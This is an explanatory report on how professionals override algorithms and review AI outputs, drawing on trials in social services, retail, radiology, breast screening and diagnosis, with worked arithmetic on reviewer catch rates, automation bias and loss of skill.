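Suppose a caseworker can override an algorithm once in two weeks. Each week there is a 50% chance that an override would help, and the gains follow an exponential distribution with an average of 4 points, so small gains are common and large ones rare. An override saved for the second week is worth half of 4, or 2 points, on average, so the caseworker should use it in the first week only if it would gain more than 2. About 61% of useful overrides meet this threshold, so the caseworker overrides in the first week about 30% of the time. The average total gain is 3.21 points, compared with 3.00 if the caseworker used the override at the first chance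 and 4.00 if there were no cap.

The spread of the gains matters as well as their average. In each row below, a useful override gains 4 points on average and the first-week threshold is 2.

| Gains from a useful override | Chance of overriding in week 1 | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 50% | 3.00 |
| Exponential, averaging 4 | 30% | 3.21 |
| 1 in nine cases out of ten, 31 in the tenth | 5% | 3.45 |

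The caseworker should let most chances to override pass if a few would gain far more than the rest, but has no reason to wait if every useful override gains the same amount. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for many common distributions of gains and any number of periods and overrides, how often to override depends on the shape of the distribution and not on the size of the gains. For example, multiplying every gain by ten raises the threshold for overriding tenfold but leaves the frequency of overrides unchanged.

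When a manager caps overrides, the period therefore matters as well as the number. An allowance that expires every Friday encourages staff to use it on small improvements. Where a rare override might prevent a disaster, as in intensive care, staff need to be able to carry over unused overrides.

The model also assumes that the caseworker judges the gain correctly. If so, a cap on overrides can only do harm, and the threshold rule only limits the loss. A cap can improve decisions only if professionals make some bad overrides, and it works best if they can tell which of their overrides are weakest.

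Suppose a caseworker wants to make ten overrides a month. Six would gain 4 points each and four would lose 8 each, for a net loss of 8. If a cap of five makes the caseworker choose more carefully, and four of the five are right, the net gain is 8. If the caseworker can't tell strong overrides from weak ones, the five will include three good and two bad on average, for a net loss of 4. That is half the loss without a cap, but banning overrides would avoid it entirely. The weaker bail judges were probably closer to this second case, because their impressions from outside the record were mostly noise.

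### Overrides in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more stability. Because caseworkers used no scoring formula at the time, the researchers trained a small decision tree on 34 facts about each household to predict the usual placement. They counted any placement that differed from the prediction as an override.

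Overrides tended to vary with the supply of places. When 4.4 more households (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers would send a household to shelter against the tree's prediction were 19% lower. The odds that they would move a household up to transitional housing were 10% higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

Caseworkers also made more overrides early in the week and the financial year. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and higher in October, when the federal financial year begins, than in most later months. In the model, people use their overrides early when each would bring a fairly similar gain.

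Pokharel and colleagues caution that these results are descriptive. Staffing and intake could produce the same calendar pattern, for instance if households that wait over the weekend arrive on Monday in a worse state. The link with free places fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people respond to scarcity. The records do not include how much each household gained, so they can't show whether the overrides helped anyone.

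### Limiting and steering overrides in retail

Shops provide some of the best field evidence on limiting overrides because they can measure profit and can ignore a manager's decision without endangering a patient or a child. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car-parts retailer whose software flagged underperforming products for removal from the shelves. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the company's buyers rejected more than half of the software's recommendations, and for 12 months the company followed their overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random.

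The stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. But for products new to the market, overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The software had no sales history for these products, while the buyers could ask suppliers what was selling. Suppliers knew because they also served the car dealerships that do warranty repairs, where demand for a new part first appears. Overrides reduced profitability overall because most of the roughly 30,000 products were mature or in decline.

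This suggests letting buyers keep the right to overrule the software on new products, but not on old ones. Simply capping the number of overrides would be less effective, since buyers could use them all up on products for which the software was better. But the result comes from one retailer, and what counts as a "new product" will differ in other kinds of work.

The fashion retailer Zara tried to influence its managers' overrides without blocking them. Its software recommended clearance prices, and one manager per country made the final decision. A pilot in two countries in 2008 raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, but after the wider launch many managers ignored the recommendations. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that in the winter 2010 sale, managers followed 61% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46% in franchise countries.

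In many overrides, managers followed an old rule of thumb and cut the price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale. The software's median recommendation was no price cut that week, while the managers' median cut was about 20%. They wanted to clear the shelves, although leaving some stock unsold can bring in more revenue. In another retail study, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers repeatedly delayed orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended waiting.

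In 2011, Zara added a measure of revenue to the managers' screens, which made no significant difference. In 2012, it added each manager's own figure for the same week and product group a year earlier. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in the other countries. It rose by 15.3 points among the quarter who had previously followed the fewest and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed the most. Some of this difference may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme the next time.

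Zara made each change in all countries at once, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013, but other things may have changed in those three years. Still, the study suggests that staff need a point of comparison before feedback is useful. For example, a caseworker who learns that 3 of 20 overrides ended badly cannot judge that result without the figure for similar cases in which colleagues followed the tool.

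### Approval, reasons and past performance

Requiring supervisor approval or written reasons makes an override take more effort. This may discourage careless overrides without stopping those a professional is willing to defend. But it may also discourage overrides based on sound judgement that is hard to put into words, especially at the end of a long shift.

Researchers have not adequately tested requirements to give written reasons in the field. They have tested the idea in a laboratory forecasting task, which is very different from a decision about someone's child or liberty. Kentucky introduced its requirement to give a reason at the same time as its new default on money bail, so the requirement's separate effect is unknown.

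Written reasons can mislead an organisation that accepts them without checking, as the Boston inspectors' complaints about travel distance might have. A reason such as "The partner moved abroad last week" is more useful than "professional judgement" because a supervisor can check it. Reasons can also help developers find facts missing from the model. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite five studies in which understanding why users departed from an algorithm led to improvements in it.

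The evidence on approval is also thin. Allegheny County's hotline workers resisted faulty scores even though they needed approval to close high-scoring cases, but there was no comparison group of workers who could close such cases without approval. Requiring approval to close a case but not to open one also gives hesitant workers a reason to open cases, which may suit an agency that fears missed abuse more than unnecessary investigations.

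If skill lasts, as it did among the bail judges, an organisation could give more authority to staff with a good record, but it takes a long time to build a reliable record for one person. If a caseworker makes 40 overrides in a year and 60% prove right, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the caseworker's true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

The organisation also needs to know what would have happened without each override. The car-parts retailer found this out by ignoring some overrides at random. A child-welfare agency could hardly ignore a worker's warning for an experiment, but it might randomly assign borderline cases to a second reviewer. For most public services, pooling results by type of case will be quicker than assessing each worker's overrides, and it may show which types of case overrides tend to improve.

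### When to divide the cases

In an invented example, an office has 70 routine cases and 30 unusual ones. The table shows the share of each type that the office decides correctly under different arrangements.

| | Routine | Unusual | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 95% | 60% | 84.5 |
| Professional alone | 85% | 80% | 83.5 |
| Professional who sees the algorithm's answer | 90% | 75% | 85.5 |
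| Algorithm for routine cases, professional for unusual | 95% | 80% | 90.5 |

Giving routine cases to the algorithm and unusual ones to the professional works much better than having the professional use the tool for both. A manager might still consider the tool a success, because the professional with the tool does slightly better than either alone. In routine cases, the algorithm makes 5 mistakes per 100. The professional corrects 3 of them but also changes 8 right answers into wrong ones, which leaves 10 mistakes. In unusual cases, the professional sometimes abandons a correct answer because of the algorithm's poor advice.

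Dividing cases between the professional and the algorithm works well when one of them is clearly better at a group of cases that the organisation can recognise in advance. Having both judge each case is better when they make different mistakes and the professional can usually tell which of them is right. In the example, a professional who corrected 3 of the algorithm's mistakes in every 100 routine cases and changed only 1 right answer to a wrong one would be more accurate than the algorithm on those cases.

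It is often hard to recognise which groups of cases need professional judgement. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) models a person who can sort cases only by the features they can see, so one category may mix cases that a machine handles well with cases it handles badly. The person hands a whole category to the machine if it performs better than they do on average in that category, and does not review its choices. The paper therefore argues that a machine's quality depends on how well the person and machine perform together.

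Some companies let staff decide case by case when to override an algorithm. At the online retailer Zalando, algorithms price most products, while managers monitor the prices and can change them, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues. This saves labour but relies on managers choosing the right prices to change.

### Radiologists with and without AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI model's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was an image classifier first published in 2019. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

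The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved towards those predictions. The predictions improved their accuracy when they showed with high confidence that a condition was absent, and reduced it when they were uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information of their own, but they combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

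To find out why, the researchers compared the radiologists with someone who weighs evidence perfectly. They expressed each opinion as log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up:

belief with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (belief without AI)

A perfect reasoner would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI adds to their own reading. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray, and so counted some of the same evidence twice.

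The radiologists could do worse with the AI than without it if they counted the same evidence twice, whereas giving the AI too little weight would only have made it less helpful. When the AI gave a condition a 20–60% chance, they raised their own estimates on average, although combining the information properly would have lowered them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats the overlap between what the person and the AI know as central to whether AI advice helps, harms or should give way to automation.

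Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign cases. The AI would decide the cases it could predict with confidence, and radiologists would decide most of the rest without seeing its prediction. Few cases would go to a radiologist assisted by the AI. Radiologists also took 4% longer to read cases when they used the AI. The best assignment for accuracy would lead to fewer costly errors than radiologists working alone and save about $4.90 in radiologists' time per case.

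The researchers calculated this policy from the experiment's data and did not try it in a hospital. They also considered one condition at a time, while a real X-ray can show several. Training radiologists might change the answer, because joint judgement would suit many more cases if they combined the evidence correctly. The researchers warn that their result may not apply to generative AI.

A second experiment, in online fact-checking, also supported dividing cases between people and AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI was confident. In the 2025 version (Agarwal et al., 2025), the best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the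 benefit of dividing the cases.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested routing on a much larger scale, in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave every scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader.

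*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women, who were randomly assigned to the trial's two groups in 2021 and 2022. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The figures below for cancers found and workload come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

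| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44.2% lower | – |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, with much less reading and no significant increase in false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. That difference could be due to chance, as the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial aimed to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and it narrowly succeeded. The AI group also had fewer large and invasive interval cancers, but Gommers and colleagues present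 those counts only as description.

The rise in sensitivity is also imperfect evidence of benefit, because some cancers found at screening would never have caused symptoms. Finding more of these raises sensitivity without helping the women concerned. A clear fall in interval cancers would be better evidence, but the trial was too small to establish a modest fall.

MASAI introduced routing and marks on the scans together, so the trial can't separate their effects on the extra detection. The saving in work came mainly from routing, since most scans had one reader instead of two. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial supports giving less human attention to low-risk cases but did not test removing human readers.

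*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, within the study's margin, and so did AI alone. The radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading the scans. In one version of the process, a scan with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Keeping the readings separate and combining them by a rule means that radiologists don't have to work out how much the AI's result adds to their own reading.

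Results from routine screening are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark's programme introduced AI, cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens and the reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between the women or the radiologists could explain part of the gain.

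### Does working together beat the better of the two?

Experiments on other tasks show a pattern similar to the radiology findings. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention.

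Whether combining people with AI improved results depended on which performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When the same researchers tested people on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

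Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's newer review covers generative AI and almost entirely different studies from their earlier one. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects included a test of the AI alone, so the shortfall rests on much less evidence than the gain. The researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

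Both reviews offer limited support for dividing work between people and AI. Only 3 of the experiments in the 2024 review divided the work in advance, and their average gain could be due to chance. The 2026 review links division of labour to better results, but Vaccaro and colleagues say that other features of those experiments could explain the link. The divided work also included parts of one task, such as research and writing, which differs from sending whole cases to either a person or an AI.

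People working with AI can outperform it even when the AI is much stronger than they are. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with help from two AI systems. People alone got slightly more than a third right, the best AI on the team got about three-quarters, and the teams got 81.7%. People gave an answer different from both AIs' only 7.7% of the time. They seem to have been most useful in choosing between the AIs' answers, which a professional who is shown a single score cannot do.

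### Drawing the line

An organisation that divides cases between an algorithm and professionals must decide how confident the algorithm should be before it acts alone, which depends on the cost of a mistake. In the radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, but people should be involved in 51% of cases if the cost is very high. The AI is equally accurate in both calculations, so engineers who set the threshold on accuracy alone would ignore the cost of mistakes.

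A confident prediction can also be wrong because of what is missing from the data. The family-support office's family F had a low estimate for lack of records, so a rule that sent only middling scores to a caseworker would leave that case with the algorithm. In the car-parts trial, the buyers were most valuable for products without a sales history, which the company could identify before anyone made a decision. A public agency could similarly do better by sending every case with thin records to a person, whatever the score, along with any case in which a nurse or teacher reports something new.

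Language models need a different test because they produce text, and there may be no score to set a threshold on. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) studies rules that either release an AI's answer or pass the case to an expert. The organisation's experts grade a set of AI answers by the standards they apply to their own work. The rule then releases as many answers as possible while keeping the error rate among released answers below a chosen limit. The amount of grading required depends on the quality of the AI, and the paper derives a minimum amount of human effort that every method needs.

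That effort can be considerable. To be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of released answers are wrong, an organisation needs experts to grade about 150 answers and find no errors. To have the same confidence for each of five languages, it needs about 750 graded answers in total. The results apply only to the kinds of case the experts graded, so the organisation may have to start again when there is a new benefit rule or a new version of the model.

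Once the algorithm settles routine cases alone, its mistakes can go unnoticed. An organisation can keep sending a random sample of those cases to professionals who do not see the algorithm's answer. If the office in the invented example sent 5 of every 70 routine cases for this check, it would have about 250 independent comparisons after 3,500 cases. These checks would also give staff some practice with routine cases, which matters because people can lose skills they no longer use.

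## Can a required human reviewer catch an algorithm's mistakes?

Checking an algorithm's output is a different job from making a decision with its help. The caseworker in the family-support office starts from the referral, listens to the nurse and treats the score as one fact among several. A reviewer is given the algorithm's result, such as a refused benefit or a prisoner rated as dangerous, and has to find the few wrong results among many right ones. If reviewers never speak to the person concerned, they also lack the private information that can justify an override.

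Software can turn a decision-maker into a reviewer. Prisons in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to predict which prisoners will reoffend. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, staff see the system's assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it, without recording a judgement of their own. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it flags go on to reoffend. These figures give little sign of independent checking, but they don't prove that staff are careless, because a prison may have good reason to treat an 18% risk as high.

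Governments rely heavily on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 documents that prescribe such review for public-sector algorithms: 23 laws and bills, 8 pieces of guidance, and 10 documents about risk scores in US criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress the discretion of the person deciding, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. All 41 rest on the assumption that a person can tell when the algorithm is wrong.

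Green argues that most research contradicts the assumption that human reviewers can catch an algorithm's mistakes. People accept wrong outputs, reject right ones and give more weight to whatever the algorithm measures. Ineffective review can also do harm by making a poor algorithm look safe to adopt and shifting the blame for its errors to junior staff. Green thinks an agency that trusts an algorithm only if staff often overrule it should improve the algorithm or drop it. The agency should also have to justify any such system publicly before using it, in Green's view.

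Part of the argument goes back to Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". An organisation adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions. The argument is most convincing where the reviewer has only the data that the algorithm used. But some outputs are easier to check than to produce. A clerk can look up whether a letter cites a real regulation faster than they could write the letter. Green's survey predates the wide use of language models, which produce many outputs of this kind.

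### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer with 200 cases in an eight-hour day and no breaks has 2.4 minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes 10 minutes, the reviewer can read 48 files that day and must confirm the other 152 without reading them.

The reviewer's accuracy matters as much as time. If an algorithm handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors corrects 20. If the reviewer also wrongly reverses 2% of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 19 errors. The review takes 40 hours at 2.4 minutes a case and reduces the number of errors from 50 to 49.

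If e is the algorithm's error rate, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches and f the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly reverses, the reduction in errors per case is:

e × c − (1 − e) × f

Review therefore reduces errors only if c/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a sound one. The reviewer in the example reverses 40% of wrong outputs and 2% of sound ones, a ratio of 20. The table shows the results when the same reviewer checks more and less accurate algorithms.

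| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Errors corrected | Sound outputs spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 16 | 64 fewer errors |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 1 fewer error |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 16 more errors |

A reviewer who was useful with a poor algorithm can thus do harm with a good one while being just as careful. If only 1% of an algorithm's outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer would agree with 99% of them, yet some of the guidance that Green surveyed treats near-total agreement as a sign that the decision is really automated.

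These totals count every error equally, but wrongly stopping a family's income could easily matter more than paying a claim that should have failed. An agency that takes this view could have reviewers check only refusals. Reviewers' mistakes would then cost the agency money but would not take away anyone's benefit.

It also helps to send reviewers the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose the agency can pick out 200 of the 1,000 cases, and those 200 contain 30 of the 50 errors. The same reviewer would correct 12 errors and change about 3 correct decisions to wrong ones. That is a net gain of 9 correct decisions in one day, compared with a net gain of 1 in five days from reviewing all 1,000 cases. No one would review the cases containing the other 20 errors, which is a reason to keep checking a random sample of the rest.

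### Why reviewers miss errors

Long before the current interest in AI, psychologists studied how people monitor a machine less closely when it usually works, which they call complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. A benefits officer who checks an algorithm's outputs between phone calls is in that position. Automation bias can also affect people who are paying attention, and can make them miss a problem because the system raised no alert.

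Green and Chen ran online experiments in which members of the public used risk scores to predict, for example, whether a defendant awaiting trial would miss court or be arrested again. According to Green, the scores made people's predictions more accurate, but people could not judge how reliable a given score was, and they usually departed from it in the wrong cases. They also showed racial bias in how they used the scores. In a later experiment, Green and Chen found that seeing a risk score led participants to give risk more weight relative to the decision's other aims, without noticing it. This is a particular problem for review because lawmakers often want a person involved so that someone considers what the score leaves out.

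The participants were not judges, and they had only a short written profile to work from. The same limits apply to a more direct test of monitoring. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how US high-school pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant received estimates from either a statistical model or another person, and both sources were equally accurate. A randomly chosen 108 participants had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust it.

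The people who could change the estimates adjusted 63% of them, but their final predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 for the group that could change nothing. They adjusted 60% of the worst quarter of estimates, which were off by at least 26 points, and 64% of the others. When they made changes, they moved the worst estimates by an average of 9.6 points and the others by 11.3. Sele and Chugunova conclude that monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake".

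The loss of accuracy was small, and it is fairly understandable that participants missed the model's errors. Its estimates are least accurate for pupils who do much better or worse than their profiles suggest, and nothing in the profiles identifies these pupils. Participants saw the same nine facts as the model, so they could not recognise its worst mistakes. A reviewer who sees only an algorithm's inputs has much the same problem.

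Reviewers can miss an algorithm's mistakes even when they can examine the evidence themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists viewed and rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was fake, and its 30% error rate was probably much higher than a hospital would accept, so the size of the fall may not apply to ordinary practice.

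Police officers have made similar mistakes outside the laboratory. Green cites Fussey and Murray's study of live facial recognition in London, in which officers judged three times as many of the computer's matches to be correct as actually were.

### Trials with current AI

Recent trials mostly involve doctors and language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. In it, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations available to half the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1%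 of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Use of the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group used it. The trial had no group working without AI, so it measures the harm from wrong advice but does not show whether the doctors would have done better with no AI advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered multiple-choice dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

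The result looks less favourable if we treat the doctors as reviewers of the AI. The published counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so although it helped the doctors, accepting all its answers would have beaten their final choices. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, a catch rate of 34%. They ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right, a wrongful reversal rate of about 10%. When the AI is wrong 12.5% of the time, review improves accuracy only if the catch rate is more than seven times the wrongful reversal rate, and here it was little more than three times.

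Two other trials are more encouraging. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of AI for lung pathology, pathologists adopted an incorrect AI output in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. That rate is low partly because the AI gave only 120 incorrect outputs. Pathologists were misled by about one in ten of them, which is still far better than the mammogram readers did.

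In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant made-up details in 6.5% of the responses of AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists usually noticed these details, and those working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. Many of the details were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex or a feature absent from the heart scan results. A specialist can check such claims against the patient's record, but someone reviewing a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend has no equivalent record to check.

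These doctors were all using a tool to make diagnoses, rather than reviewing hundreds of finished decisions. Comparable trials with officials are hard to find. Mosene, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) note that there is little empirical evidence on the conditions in which people actually make decisions in such mixed systems, even though regulators increasingly depend on them.

### What might improve review

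One remedy is to have reviewers judge the case before they see the algorithm's output. Green considers this promising and cites experiments, including one by Green and Chen, in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved results. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested whether the order matters in two simulations of justice-system decisions. Wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when participants saw it before giving their own judgement. But judging first does not fully protect reviewers, as the doctors studied by Chanda and colleagues had all written down an answer before they saw the AI's.

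Having reviewers judge cases before they see the algorithm's answer takes a lot of time, because they have to do the whole case themselves. If an unaided decision takes 12 minutes, judging all 200 cases this way would take 40 hours and remove most of the saving from automation. Judging a random 10 of them this way would take two hours. Handing some work back to people from time to time may also keep them alert in the remaining cases. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as an established way of preventing complacency, although the supporting research concerns older kinds of automation.

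An organisation can also add known errors to the reviewer's queue. The trial in Pakistan used such seeded errors to measure how doctors reacted, but none of the trials above tested seeding as a regular part of a reviewer's job. Its clearest use is to measure the share of errors a reviewer catches, which is otherwise invisible. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 seeded errors, the catch rate is about 40%, give or take 14 percentage points. Reviewing those 50 cases takes two hours at 2.4 minutes each. Somebody must remove the seeded errors before they affect a real person, and a second person must recheck some of the reviewer's reversals to see how many were mistakes.

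Explanations have done little to help reviewers catch an algorithm's mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing what had influenced the AI did not remove the harm. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, letting doctors read the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers, and fluent reasoning can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

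Reviewers can check an AI's cited sources, but they may still accept a wrong answer if a source seems to support it. When the AI in the dermatology study was wrong and the doctor had initially been right, doctors who saw no support in its sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Doctors who thought at least one source supported the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The doctors were not randomly assigned to see supportive sources, so harder questions may account for some of the gap. Reviewers may also lack the time to check, since reading three sources at one minute each would take longer than the reviewer's 2.4 minutes.

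Warning doctors about individual cases has worked better. In June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reported a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had received AI training. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

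Glancing at a traffic light takes seconds, so this remedy may take reviewers the least time. However, researchers had inserted the errors, and other models may detect those more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. A green light on a wrong answer could also make reviewers more trusting. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it's unclear which of them helped.

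Smaller caseloads might help reviewers who have only 2.4 minutes per case, but none of these experiments compared similar reviewers with different caseloads. The research on complacency suggests that removing competing tasks would help. Allowing 12 minutes per case would require five reviewers instead of one for the same 200 cases. Using AI does not necessarily free up that time. *AI Consilium* summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors using GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer.

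A review is pointless unless the reviewer has real authority to reverse the algorithm's output, and granting that authority takes almost no time. But authority alone is not enough. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's study could change any estimate as much as they liked, and US judges have long been free to overrule risk scores, often with poor results.

Training does not seem to be enough either. The doctors in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. Since all of them were trained, the trial can't show how much the training helped. Green reports that Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system, but accepts that training can reduce some aspects of it.

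### Loss of skill

Reviewers need to know what a good decision looks like, and they may forget if they stop making decisions themselves. Even a small loss of skill would matter. In the example with 50 errors in 1,000 cases, if the catch rate fell from 40% to 30%, reviewers would correct 15 errors but spoil 19 correct outputs, so review would introduce more errors than it removed.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the software was introduced and 648 in the three months after.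 Doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

The finding fits a loss of skill or attention, but the study was observational. Patients differed between the two periods, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

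A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
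|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

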